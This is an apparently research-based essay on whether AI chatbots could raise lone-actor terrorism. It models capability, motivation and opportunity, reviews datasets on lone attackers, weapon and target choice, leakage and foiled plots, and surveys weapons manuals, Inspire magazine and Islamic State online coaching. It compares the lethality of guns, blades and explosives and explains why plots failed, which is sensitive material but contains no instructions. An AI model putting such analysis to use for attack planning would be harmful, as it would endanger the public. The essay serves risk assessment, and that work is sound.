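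The share who are able also depends on what they are trying to do. In RAND's *Understanding Why Terrorist Operations Succeed or Fail* (2009), Brian Jackson and David Frelinger explain success by the match between a group's capabilities and resources, the requirements of the operation, and the security measures it faces. Nearly everybody is able to carry out some kind of violent attack, so capability has almost no headroom for the simplest attacks. For a technically demanding attack, $c$ may be close to zero and the headroom enormous. Whether capability is the binding constraint on lone actors therefore depends on the type of attack.

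Demanding attacks have so much headroom partly because their crime scripts have many steps. If a plan has ten steps and a person has an even chance at each, the chance of completing all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Help that makes one step certain only doubles that chance, while help that makes five steps certain raises it to one in 32. *Who Should We Fear More* presents a simple model of biological risk with a similar structure. When an attack has many necessary steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, a weak actor quickly becomes the more likely perpetrator. Both calculations treat the steps as independent. In practice, a person who manages one hard step is probably better than average at the next, so the chance of completing the whole script is higher than multiplying gives, and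 the gain from help is smaller.

### When one factor moves another

Multiplying factors to estimate risk is safe when the factors do not affect each other. Engineers have long estimated flood risk by multiplying the chance of a flood, the chance that the defences fail and the damage that would follow. This works well because weak levees do not make high water more likely. Several American methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorists used the same formula, and Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that it could lead officials to spend money in the wrong places. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three factors but rejected multiplying them for terrorism, because a choice that affects one also affects the others.

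The simple model of lone actors has the same weakness, but it can be corrected up to a point. For small changes, the effect of capability on attacks is

$$\frac{\%\text{ change in } A}{\%\text{ change in } c} = 1 + \varepsilon_M + \varepsilon_o$$

Here $\varepsilon_M$ is the percentage change in the number of people with intent when the share who are able rises by 1 percent, and $\varepsilon_o$ is the corresponding change in the share who get through. If both are zero, this is the original rule of 1 percent for 1 percent.

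Skill and intent may be correlated, which makes $\varepsilon_o$ negative. Someone determined to carry out a difficult attack may spend two years learning how, so people who already have the skill tend to be persistent. Those who learn it from an AI system would then be more likely to give up at the next difficulty. But greater skill can also make $\varepsilon_o$ positive. An attacker who lacks a skill often has to ask somebody for help, and that person may call the police. Asking an AI system avoids this risk, unless the company that runs it is watching for such requests.

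Easier means may also draw in new people, which would make $\varepsilon_M$ positive. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) presents a model that allows for this, called COM-B, which was developed for designing public health programmes. In COM-B, capability, opportunity and motivation together produce behaviour. These three conditions come partly from a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and partly from the old requirement in American criminal law to show means, opportunity and motive. Unlike the intelligence formula, COM-B lets capability and opportunity influence motivation, and lets the behaviour itself change all three. A person who learns to cook may start to want to, and someone who has only daydreamed about a massacre might start to plan one after learning that it is feasible. Michie and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, which must vary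 greatly between behaviours, and they tested their scheme on policies about smoking and obesity.

Attackers can also switch methods, so the total has to be counted across all methods. As with phone cloning, a rise in one type of attack can overstate the rise in attacks overall, but it may still understate the rise in harm.

### A thousand people with intent

An invented example shows how much a type of attack's share of all attacks can differ from its share of the harm. Suppose that 1,000 people in a large country intend an attack this year, and 2 percent of them, or 20 people, have the skill for a complex one. Half of the 20 try it, a fifth of those ten succeed, and each success does 20 units of harm. Each of the other 990 people has a 5 percent chance of carrying out a simple attack that does 1 unit. The expected result is 2 complex attacks that do 40 units of harm and 49.5 simple ones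 that do 49.5 units, for a total of 89.5.

Now suppose that an AI system raises the skilled share to 10 percent. Fifty people try a complex attack and ten succeed, while the remaining 950 carry out 47.5 simple attacks. Attacks rise by 12 percent, but harm is 2.8 times as large. The table shows some variations.

| Change from the starting point | Attacks | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 89.5 |
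| Skilled share rises to 10 percent | 57.5 | 247.5 |
| The same, but guardians halve the success of complex attacks | 52.5 | 147.5 |
| Skilled share rises to 10 percent, but only a tenth of the newly skilled try | 52.7 | 121.1 |
| Skilled share rises to 10 percent and 200 more people form the intent | 69.0 | 297.0 |
| Skilled share stays at 2 percent, but the chance of a simple attack doubles | 101.0 | 139.0 |

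In this example, capability is the binding constraint on harm but not on the number of attacks. Having five times as many skilled people adds only six attacks, whereas doubling the chance that the others carry out a simple attack adds almost fifty. Even if all 1,000 people became skilled, the number of attacks would rise only to 125, but harm would rise to 2,025 units, more than twenty times its starting level. Someone who counted only attacks would therefore underestimate how much skill matters.

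The difference comes from people switching from the simple method to the complex one, which raises each person's expected harm from 0.05 units to 4. If complex attacks succeeded only 3 percent of the time, greater skill would reduce the total number of attacks slightly, from 49.8 to 49.0, but harm would still rise by 40 percent. Below a success rate of 0.25 percent, harm would fall too, because people would be switching from a method that sometimes works to one that almost never does. This last result assumes that people who fail at the complex attack do not go back to the simple one.

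In the example, guardians who halve the success rate of complex attacks prevent a good part of the added harm, but harm still ends up well above where it started. To cancel the effect of the extra skill completely, they would have to cut that rate from 20 percent to about 4 percent. Harm reaches only 121.1 units if few of the newly skilled people attempt an attack, so the correlation between skill and persistence limits harm more than guardians do in this example.

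*Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) suggests setting aside novel threats that existing security can handle and ranking the rest by how easily an attacker could carry them out. This is sensible advice for a planner who would otherwise chase every alarming scenario, but it gives complex attacks a low rank. At the starting point of the example, those attacks are 4 percent of the total but cause 45 percent of the harm. The ranking also goes out of date when AI makes a hard attack easier.

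### Telling the hypotheses apart

Ricardo Hausmann, quoted in *What do people make of growth diagnostics*, explains that different constraints on growth produce different symptoms, so one can diagnose the constraint much as a doctor diagnoses an illness. Different constraints on attacks should also produce different symptoms. Capability, motivation and opportunity multiply together, so all three matter and the predictions below differ in degree.

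| Observation | If capability binds | If motivation binds | If opportunity binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where most plans end | In failed preparation or a botched attempt | In talk, or in plans that people drop unprompted | In an arrest, a report to the police or a protected target |
| What people with intent and skill do | Attack much more often, or far more harmfully, than the unskilled | Mostly nothing, like the unskilled | Attack mainly when they have access and nobody is watching |
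| What happens when instruction improves | Attacks or harm rise, mostly among untrained people | Little changes | Little changes |
| What happens when guardians withdraw | A small rise | A small rise | A large rise |

The best-known argument for motivation comes from the sociologist Charles Kurzman, whose book *The Missing Martyrs* (2011) asks why there are so few Muslim terrorists. As Publishers Weekly summarises the puzzle, acts of violence are easy to commit and many people resent the West, yet very few of more than a billion Muslims turn to terrorism. If violence is that easy, $c$ and $o$ are already high and the small number of attacks must come from a small $M$. This is a strong argument about simple attacks, but it doesn't apply to complex ones, which are not easy. It therefore supports motivation as the constraint on how often attacks happen, but leaves open what limits the harm they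 do.

On capability, *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists* (Schneier 2009) quotes research that found committed militants surprisingly careless and prone to basic mistakes. This was partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Experience of guerrilla warfare did not transfer well to attacks in cities, and experience of urban attacks was hard to get. But the research also found basic errors in the attacks of September 2001 in the United States, March 2004 in Madrid and July 2005 in London, all of which killed many people. Mistakes are evidence that capability is the binding constraint only if they made attacks fail. These three attacks were also carried out by groups rather than lone actors.

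Some failures fit two columns of the table at once. In 2007 the Homeland Security Institute studied eight plots against aircraft and passenger trains. Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* quotes a summary of the study, which says that events before the attack did most to decide the outcome and that the plotters' own poor secrecy was one thing that exposed plots. An arrest that results from poor secrecy looks like the work of guardians, but a more skilled plotter might have escaped it. The useful question about each case is whether the plot would have gone ahead if the plotter had been more skilled but just as closely watched. If so, more skill can defeat the guardians too.

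The records are also skewed toward completed attacks. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, several widely used public terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks. A list of completed attacks includes only people who had enough capability, motivation and opportunity, so researchers cannot use it to learn what stops others. People who considered an attack and quietly gave up rarely appear in any database.

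A change that affects only one factor, like the switch to safer domestic gas, would be better evidence, but its effect on harm can still take years to show. Suppose the country in the example has 20 people with intent instead of 1,000, and everything else is the same. It can expect one successful complex attack every 25 years before the AI system arrives, and one every five years afterwards. Expected harm nearly triples, but if such attacks occur independently, there is a 55 percent chance ($e^{-0.6}$) of seeing none in the first three years after the change.

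## What held lone attackers back before AI?

Before AI chatbots became common, lone actors mostly attacked with guns, knives and other weapons that take little skill to use. Millions of people could have done the same but almost none did, so a lack of skill cannot explain why such attacks were rare. It might explain why most of the attacks killed few people, if attackers picked simple weapons because they lacked the skill for anything more complicated.

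The evidence comes mainly from lists of known attackers. *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Spaaij and Hamm, 2015) found considerable problems in research on lone actors, including its definitions, methods and inferences, so it matters how researchers compiled each list.

### Who is in the datasets

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined the backgrounds, contacts and earlier behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists. They found no common profile. Many were socially isolated, but lone actors also regularly had dealings with a wider movement or organisation.

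Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, looked more closely at what attackers did beforehand. They kept the 43 of the 119 cases with the most information about planning and added 12 others, for a total of 55 people in Europe and North America, with cases up to 2015. They excluded pairs and trios. One researcher coded 198 variables for each person as yes, no, unknown or not applicable. The team had police files for only five Dutch cases and otherwise relied on press reports, court documents and biographies. Most of the 55 are also among the 119, so agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent samples would be.

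RUSI, a British defence think tank, led the Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project, which searched public sources for plots in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) reports 98 plots involving 120 people. Individuals were behind 79 of the plots, pairs 12 and trios seven. Seventy-two plots ended in an attack: 60 by individuals, six by pairs and six by trios. There were too few pairs and trios to show whether having accomplices makes a plot more likely to end in an attack. The database also includes some school shooters, whom a stricter definition of terrorism might exclude.

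Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) has the most recent figures, which cover what EU governments classed as terrorism in 2025. Chatbots were widely available by then, so these figures serve only as a comparison with the record from before AI. Governments reported 45 attacks, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and three failed. The completed attacks killed six people. Lone actors carried out 12 of the completed attacks, nine with a blade.

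### Months of planning and a lot of talk

In Schuurman and colleagues' sample of lone attackers, 71 percent had at least a rudimentary plan and only 11 percent acted spontaneously. Most preparations began months or years before the attack or arrest. Typically, the person first mixed with radicals, then voiced extreme beliefs, then spoke of violence and began to gather the means for it. They usually chose a target late in this process.

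The timings are rough, and the researchers call them suggestive. They also chose the best-documented cases, which probably favours long plots, because someone who picks up a knife and attacks the same afternoon leaves little to document. In a later review, *Lone-actor terrorism*, Gill still concludes that attacks are rarely sudden, but adds that this may be changing.

A plan that takes months gives a person time to lose interest. Believing in violence was also often not enough to make someone start planning. In 44 percent of cases, Schuurman and colleagues found that a specific trigger, such as a personal setback, preceded the planning.

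Many attackers also disclosed their grievance or intent to others before the attack, which is known as leakage. Gill and colleagues found that other people generally knew about the grievance, ideology or intention. In 64 percent of their cases, family or friends knew that the person specifically intended to take part in terrorism. Among the 55 cases, 86 percent had told others of their extreme convictions, about a third had spoken of wanting to commit an unspecified attack, and 26 percent had revealed a specific intention.

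In the European project, Ellis and colleagues found a lower rate, with 46 percent of perpetrators leaking. About a third of those who leaked revealed only their ideology, so roughly 30 percent of all 120 perpetrators gave away an intention or details of a plan. Much of the gap probably comes from incomplete records, since many entries in the project's database are "unknown" and researchers can only code a remark if somebody reported it. The National Institute of Justice reports that more than half of American public mass shooters, whatever their motive, leaked, and it describes most leaks as a cry for help.

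Leakage gives guardians an opportunity to intervene only if it comes early enough. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) examines the man who committed the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, in Pittsburgh in 2018. Looking back, the researchers found that he had shown 72 percent of the warning signs on a standard checklist, but he announced his intention only moments before he began.

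### How plots ended

Of the 98 European plots, 26 never became attacks. Excluding people identified during or just after an incident, police discovered 40 percent of right-wing perpetrators by chance, through an accident with the perpetrator's own device or an investigation into something else, such as urinating on a railway platform. Intelligence work led to 88 percent of interventions against religiously inspired plotters.

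Even so, 75 percent of religiously inspired plots ended in an attack, compared with 55 percent of right-wing ones, so closer surveillance did not coincide with a lower rate of attack. Ellis and colleagues suggest that religiously inspired attackers may have been more effective.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many attacks guardians were preventing. If all 98 plots had gone ahead, there would have been 36 percent more attacks than the 72 that took place. Europol's figures imply a larger effect. Completing all 45 of the 2025 attacks would have roughly doubled the number, and completing all 24 jihadist attacks, of which governments foiled 15, would have multiplied that number by 2.7. Governments know about plots that never reach the newspapers, which may explain much of the difference. Their figures also include attacks by groups, but eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* attributes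 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks in 2024 to lone actors, so groups do not account for most of the jihadist figures.

Guardians could also have done better. Almost half of the 55 attackers that Schuurman and colleagues studied came into contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often for unrelated offences, and 27 percent were already suspected of terrorism. Only 26 percent took any steps to keep the plot secret. Nevertheless, 74 percent carried out an attack, though some of those attacks failed.

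Research on mass shootings compares foiled and completed attacks, but studies define these categories differently. Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), in *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings*, call a shooting completed if at least four people die, and use "foiled" and "failed" only for cases with no victim casualties. *Averting Tragedy* combines plots stopped in advance with attacks stopped in progress. Silva (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Foiled and Completed Mass Shootings*, compared perpetrators, motives and targets in the United States from 2000 to 2019. For the same years, *Assessing leakage-based mass shooting prevention* (2024) found that attackers who leaked their plans were more likely to be foiled. That fits the idea that telling others brings in guardians, although people who leak may also be less determined or less careful in other ways.

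### Why attackers choose simple weapons

*Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (Clarke and Newman, 2007) argues that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from other crime and that terrorists choose targets and weapons rationally. They describe the weapons that attract terrorists with the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user.

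A kitchen knife meets most of these criteria but is not very destructive. A homemade bomb is destructive if it works, but it is complicated, unreliable and dangerous to its maker. A gun is destructive and reliable, but how easy it is to get depends on the country. So these criteria predict that people without help will tend to avoid bombs, and will use guns where they can get them and knives where they can't.

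The European data fit this fairly well. Firearms were the most common choice, at 31 percent, followed by mixed weapons at 21, explosives at 17 and blades at 12. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it to estimate average deaths per plot, including failed plots.

| Weapon | Plots that became attacks | Deaths per attack | Deaths per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 100% | 6.65 | 6.65 |
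| Blades | 92% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Explosives | 45% | 0.57 | 0.26 |

By this estimate, a person who chose a knife over a bomb could expect to kill at least as many people. Explosives account for 4 percent of about 195 deaths, or roughly eight, and the bomb that Anders Breivik set off in Oslo in 2011 killed eight. So the other bombers in this database killed almost nobody. Breivik then shot 69 people dead. Without those 69 deaths, the average for firearms falls from 6.65 to about 4, still far above the averages for blades and explosives. The numbers of plots are small, so the gap between blades and explosives could easily be chance, but the gap between guns and everything else is too large for that.

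Lone actors have since moved towards cheaper and simpler means. Binder, Kenyon and Baker-Beall (2022), in *Lone Actor Terrorism*, cite several studies in which attackers largely used whatever was at hand, and they think this helps explain the rise in attacks with vehicles and knives. Of the 12 attacks that lone actors completed in the EU in 2025, only one involved a gun and one a vehicle. The earlier European figures include plots that never became attacks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large.

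MURDEROUS is better at explaining these choices than it would have been at predicting them. It lists nine criteria without weighting them, so if bombs had become popular, "destructive" would have explained that too. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (*CTC Sentinel*, 2026) note that nobody has validated the list empirically, but they still think terrorists have generally preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

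Differences between countries provide a reasonable test of one of the criteria, "obtainable". The United Kingdom had about a fifth as many legally owned guns per head as France or Germany. It had 38 of the 98 plots, but they killed only two people, neither with a gun. France had 11 plots, and four gun attacks there killed 19 people. All five attacks in Germany involved guns. British plotters may also have been less ambitious, as some set fires in revenge for an earlier murder. Even so, access to guns seems to have mattered a great deal.

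### Why they choose ordinary targets

Clarke and Newman's book *Outsmarting the Terrorists* gives a companion list for targets, EVIL DONE. An attractive target is exposed, vital to society, iconic, legitimate in the eyes of the attacker's supporters, destructible, occupied, near and easy to reach.

Lone actors seem to care more about the second half of the list. Civilians were the most common target in the European plots, at 35 percent. Schuurman and colleagues found that 60 percent of their sample were constrained in choosing a target, often by how accessible or well protected it was. A few worried that friends or relatives might get hurt.

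Ease alone doesn't explain which targets attackers choose. Police officers are trained and often armed, yet they are a common target. Alruqi (2026), in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, counted 109 attacks by lone actors with blades worldwide, and 22 percent of them targeted the police or the military. Those attackers presumably accepted a harder target because their supporters would see it as legitimate. EVIL DONE treats occupied targets as more attractive, but left-wing and anarchist attackers in the EU in 2025 mainly chose buildings and vehicles and hurt nobody. A target's appeal depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve, so EVIL DONE cannot replace an account of motive.

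### Why were attacks with common tools so rare?

The European figures support Kurzman's argument that simple attacks are rare because few people are motivated to commit them. Lone actors completed only 12 attacks in 2025 in the EU, which has about 450 million people. Guardians cannot explain a number this low, because even if they had secretly stopped 99 of every 100 people who set out to attack, there would have been only 1,200 such people.

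Changes over time support the same conclusion. Alruqi found four knife attacks by unaffiliated individuals between 2008 and 2013 and 93 between 2014 and 2020, a twentyfold rise in the annual rate. The underlying database probably missed some cases, but its compilers looked for lone actors throughout both periods. In 2014 the Islamic State declared a caliphate and was calling on supporters abroad to attack, while knives became little or no easier to buy or use. Some of the increase may come from attackers who would otherwise have used another weapon, but Ellis and colleagues also found that lone-actor plots of all kinds increased up to 2014, even allowing for better online news archives.

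The number of attacks can fall again even while knives remain easy to get. CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* finds that jihadist plots and attacks in the country have been few since the Islamic State lost its territory, despite the deadly attack in New Orleans in January 2025. Better policing may have contributed, but it would hardly explain the earlier rise. Single events can also create motives. After two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London in 2013, revenge for his death was part of the motive for 47 percent of right-wing perpetrators in Britain.

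This argument depends partly on treating moral barriers to killing as a matter of motivation. Schuurman and colleagues, like Ekblom, count the ability to overcome these barriers as capability, and under that definition capability does limit the number of attacks.

Capability also seems to affect motivation. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people must believe an attack is feasible to keep wanting to carry it out. They found that many lone actors began to gather weapons before they had thought much about a particular attack, and suggest that some people may fit their intentions to their abilities. If so, greater capability could lead some people to keep plans they would otherwise have dropped. The timing data are too rough to show how often this happens.

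### Did a lack of skill limit the harm?

Of the 55 lone actors, 44 percent tried to build an explosive device, so simple weapons were not everyone's first choice. Fewer than half of the European explosives plots became attacks, and those attacks rarely killed anyone, even when the plotters had found instructions online.

But several things besides a lack of skill can stop a bombing. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure. According to Europol, they were discovered through their internet searches for instructions. They lacked knowledge, and searching for it alerted a guardian. Accidents during preparation are better evidence that a lack of skill stopped an attacker, because a more competent person would probably have avoided them.

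Military experience offers a more direct comparison. Perpetrators with military training killed an average of 2.29 people each, while those without it killed 1.47, or 0.68 if Breivik is excluded. Others stopped 18 percent of the attacks planned by people with military experience and 36 percent of those planned by people without it. Both differences are what one would expect if greater skill makes attackers deadlier and guardians less effective. But people with military experience may also differ from others in persistence, physical confidence and access to guns, and Breivik, the deadliest attacker in the database, had no military training.

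Groups generally have more skill, money and people than individuals do, and they usually kill more people per attack. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared the two in 15 developed countries from 1970 to 2010. Phillips's summary for Good Authority, *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016), reports that the average group attack killed almost one person and the typical lone attack about half as many. These averages may understate what groups can do. According to an article from the LSE, most terrorist attacks kill nobody and some movements deliberately avoid killing, so a low death toll may reflect restraint.

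In the United States the pattern is reversed, and lone actors are usually deadlier than groups. Phillips argues that strong American counter-terrorism makes it hard for organisations to carry out attacks, while a person acting alone is harder to notice. That would explain why groups do badly there, but not why American lone actors kill more people than lone actors elsewhere. He leaves that question open but mentions easier access to high-capacity weapons as one possible reason. If weapons are the reason, access to a powerful tool can outweigh the advantages of an organisation.

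Alruqi also compared individuals and groups using the same kind of weapon. Lone actors with blades killed about one person for every three they wounded, while groups killed 2.7 for every one they wounded. The difference probably owes little to skill with a knife, because the group attacks include massacres in civil wars and more often involved assassinations and hostage-taking.

Conditions at the scene matter too. In *Investigating the Applicability of Situational Crime Prevention to the Public Mass Violence Context*, Joshua Freilich, Steven Chermak and Brent Klein called for more protection at higher-risk settings and proposed ways to test whether it reduces harm. In one such test, *Situational Crime Prevention as a Harm Mitigation Policy for Active Shooter Incidents*, Greene-Colozzi and Freilich (2024) examined 555 sites of active shootings and mass public shootings and found fewer casualties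 where situational prevention was stronger overall. Better-protected places may differ in other ways that could explain this result, such as having more staff. Because the study includes only sites that were attacked, it also can't measure how many attackers the protection deterred.

These findings suggest that the harm from the methods lone actors actually used depended at least as much on access to guns as on know-how. A clear explanation of how to use a gun would have done little for a British plotter who couldn't get one. Skill mattered for bombs, but even Breivik's working bomb killed far fewer people than his guns did. A lack of capability could limit harm much more for methods that hardly any lone actor has managed to use, such as biological weapons, but the datasets contain too few of these cases to show how much.

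### The people who left no record

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their database misses plots that people abandoned or the authorities broke up early. So the finding that about three-quarters of plots became attacks applies only to plots that got far enough for a journalist to hear about them.

Whether motivation or capability held lone attackers back depends most on how many people gave up because the attack they wanted was too difficult. Imagine a man who wants to do something spectacular and has no interest in stabbing passers-by, however easily he could get a knife. After a few evenings of reading, he decides that his plan is beyond him and drops it. He appears to have lost heart, but he would have carried on if he had been more capable. There may be many such people or hardly any. If there are many, the scarcity of knife attacks greatly understates how many people better instruction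 could turn into attackers.

To find out what stops people from attacking, researchers would need to compare attackers with people who had the same intention and never acted. *The Base Rate Study* instead compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder and no job, and less likely to have been to university. This comparison helps identify which traits are unusual among attackers, but it doesn't show what stops other people from acting. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* describes a detailed dataset, released in 2026, on how American mass shooters behaved before their attacks, but it covers only perpetrators.

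Foiled plots are misleading in a different way, because careless and talkative people are easier to catch. Suppose that half of 100 plotters talk about their plans, and that guardians stop 60 percent of the talkers and 10 percent of the others. Guardians then stop 35 plotters, 30 of whom talked. Of the 65 who carry out their attacks, only 20 talked, or 31 percent. Anyone who studied only the foiled plots would conclude that 86 percent of plotters talk, when only half do.

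The same thing happens with skill. If clumsy plotters are easier to catch, foiled plots will make would-be attackers look less competent than they are on average, and completed attacks will make them look more competent. Combining the two helps only if researchers find both kinds of case equally often, and they don't. A completed attack usually makes the news, while the police may keep an early arrest quiet, and a person who gave up because the plan was too hard may never have told anyone.

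## Did earlier spreads of weapons instructions lead to more attacks?

Weapons manuals have circulated for well over a century. Some attackers have used them, but there is little historical evidence that attacks rose each time instructions became easier to get. These manuals are the nearest precedent for a chatbot that gives cheap expert advice. How good a precedent they are depends on why so many readers failed, because a tool that answers questions would remove only some of the obstacles they faced.

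### A century of manuals

The anarchist Johann Most published a pioneering weapons manual in German in 1885. The best-known American one, *The Anarchist Cookbook*, followed in 1971, and many more later appeared online. Ann Larabee's book *The Wrong Hands* tells this history. *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America* (Anderson, 2016) describes it as mainly a history of explosives manuals. According to Segal's (2015) review of Larabee's book, manuals were always easy to get and many owners never meant to act on them. Many perpetrators also said they had been unable to make the weapons.

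Much of the evidence linking manuals to violence comes from trials, which give a skewed picture. After the deadly Haymarket rally in Chicago in 1886, prosecutors won convictions partly by showing that Johann Most's manual had been near the defendants. Police search suspects' homes and find manuals there, but they don't search the homes of sympathisers who do nothing. Even if half of all plotters owned a manual, that wouldn't show a link unless ownership was less common among other sympathisers.

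Even a killer who clearly used a manual may not have needed it. Lansing City Pulse's *Explosive contents* mentions a lawsuit against the publisher Paladin over a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought the book murdered three people in Maryland in 1993, and their relatives sued. The book may have shaped how he did it, but he killed for money that one victim's former husband had offered him. Paladin settled in 1999, before a jury could decide how much the book had contributed.

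The history of printed manuals shows that instructions alone don't turn most readers into attackers. But it doesn't rule out a small effect, such as one extra attack every few years, which could still matter if the attack were deadly enough.

### *Inspire* and its readers

In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine that mixed propaganda with instructions for people acting alone in the West. In *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, Conway, Parker and Looney counted 43 instructional guides in 26 issues of three jihadi magazines. *Inspire* published 34 of them, most often about explosives.

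To explain the magazine's appeal, Lemieux, Brachman and colleagues (2014), in *Inspire Magazine*, used the information, motivation and behavioural skills model, which psychologists developed for HIV prevention. In this model, people change their behaviour when they have three things:

- Information about the behaviour and its benefits.
- Motivation, which includes their own attitudes, a belief that people who matter to them would approve, and a sense of being in danger if they do nothing.
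- Behavioural skills, which include confidence that they can do it.

Information and motivation affect behavior largely through skills. A patient may understand his treatment and want to get better, but still miss doses because he can't fit them into his day.

Lemieux and colleagues found all three elements in *Inspire*. This finding doesn't show what readers learned from the magazine, and they warn against exaggerating its importance. They also point out that its separate pieces were not new. Any uplift over what was already online came from combining a reason to attack with instructions in one colloquially written magazine.

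The model also leaves out opportunity, which COM-B, a similar model from public health, includes. The omission makes sense for a patient who already has the pills and whom nobody is trying to stop, but a would-be bomber has to obtain materials without alarming anyone.

Lemieux and colleagues describe five plots in the United States before 2013 that were linked to *Inspire*. In three of them, an informant or undercover agent was working alongside the plotter, and the FBI had supplied at least one fake bomb. In a fourth, a gun-shop clerk became suspicious of a soldier's questions and called the police. Guardians stopped these men before it was clear whether they had learned enough to succeed.

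In May 2012, RANE's *Return of al Qaeda's Inspire Magazine* (2012) noted that security officials had prevented every attack in the West that the magazine had encouraged. Eleven months later, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding nearly 300. The surviving brother reportedly told interrogators that they had learned how to make the bombs from *Inspire*. The earlier failures had been weak evidence of safety, because even if each plot has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, there is about a one-in-six chance that eight in a row will fail.

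The Boston Marathon bombing is the best evidence that published instructions have contributed to deaths, though it was carried out by two brothers rather than a lone actor. It is still uncertain how much the instructions in Inspire magazine helped them. They could have found similar instructions elsewhere, and prosecutors later argued that they would have struggled to build the bombs without training or help.

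Instructions can also spread an idea without teaching much skill. Lemieux and colleagues describe a British group that took one of its attack ideas, using a vehicle, directly from *Inspire*. Vehicle attacks later became more common, but by then the Islamic State was also calling for them, so it's hard to say how much of the rise came from the magazine.

### What instructions leave out

The political scientist Michael Kenney thought that online instructions had helped terrorists less than most people assumed. His *Beyond the Internet* (2010) distinguishes *techne* from *mētis*. *Techne* is technical knowledge that an expert can write down as steps and that holds everywhere. *Mētis* is practical skill that comes from experience and varies from place to place. *Mētis* is close to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. For example, someone can ride a bicycle without being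 able to explain how they keep their balance, and nobody learns to ride by reading an explanation.

For the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney spent five months interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts in Britain and Spain. He compares two groups of bombers in Britain. The men who attacked London in 2005 had modest backgrounds, but all their bombs went off, killing 56 people, including the four bombers. The group behind the 2007 car bombs in London and Glasgow included medical doctors, but their bombs failed. Their general education evidently did not make up for a lack of bomb-making skill.

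However, the comparison doesn't isolate practical skill, because two of the London bombers had trained in Pakistan and may have had better instruction as well as more practice. One official British report said that someone with experience had likely advised the bombers, while another said that making the bombs did not take a great deal of expertise.

The bombers who attacked trains in Madrid in 2004 had lived in Spain for years, and several were experienced drug traffickers. Their criminal contacts led them to a former miner who could get them explosives. Kenney counts this as practical knowledge, but much of it was access to materials, which belongs under opportunity. A lone actor with the same knowledge would still have lacked the connection to the miner.

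Kenney's account of secrecy is more convincing. People gain practical skill by practising, which can attract attention. If they avoid practising, they make more mistakes, which can also attract attention. Kenney found that some militants delayed live practice until the last day of training, which was safer but taught them less. His earlier report, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), found that terrorists learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists, an option a lone actor doesn't have.

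Holbrook (2015) used court documents to reconstruct the online activity of two British plotters who tried to learn from written instructions. They had downloaded a huge collection of manuals and at least one issue of *Inspire*, but repeatedly failed to make a working device. They then turned to search engines with basic technical questions. About three weeks after their experiments began, police who were on a visit unrelated to terrorism discovered the plot at an address one of them used.

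Holbrook concludes that they lacked the sophistication and resolve to carry out their plans, but three weeks is not long, and they might have succeeded eventually. They already had more instructions than they could use, but they seem to have lacked someone who could tell them what they had done wrong.

### When the instructions came from a person

Terrorist groups have tried to provide that kind of help. *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'*, a study of al-Qaeda's online courses, found that the courses attracted a lot of interest but few active participants. Some Islamic State members went further and advised supporters abroad one to one through encrypted messages. This is a closer precedent for a chatbot than any manual, because the supporters could ask questions.

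Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, in CTC Sentinel (2017), documented 14 American cases of contact with online Islamic State advisers, involving 19 people, and called online coaching a game changer. John Mueller disagreed later in the same journal. Only seven of the cases were plots to attack inside the United States, and they killed nobody except some of the attackers. Of 38 plots in Europe between 2014 and late 2016 with some link to the Islamic State, 19 reportedly involved online instruction. A few of these were deadly, but Mueller found only one in which coaching clearly seemed to have played a substantial part, the murder of an elderly priest in France. The two teenagers who killed him used a blade, so they needed little technical help.

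Mueller blames the failures on the people receiving the advice, the advice and the police. Many of the supporters were careless, troubled or talkative. Islamic State advisers spent at least 17 months on a small group in India and arranged for it to receive guns and bomb materials, but the guns were rusty and the group couldn't make the bombs work. In another case, an adviser unknowingly put an American supporter in touch with an FBI informant.

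Not all of these problems carry over to AI. A capable AI system could give better technical advice than a militant with a phone in Syria, and it would not introduce anyone to an informant. But it would be advising the same sort of people, and someone who posts his plans online can give himself away however good the advice is.

### Materials and the people who sell them

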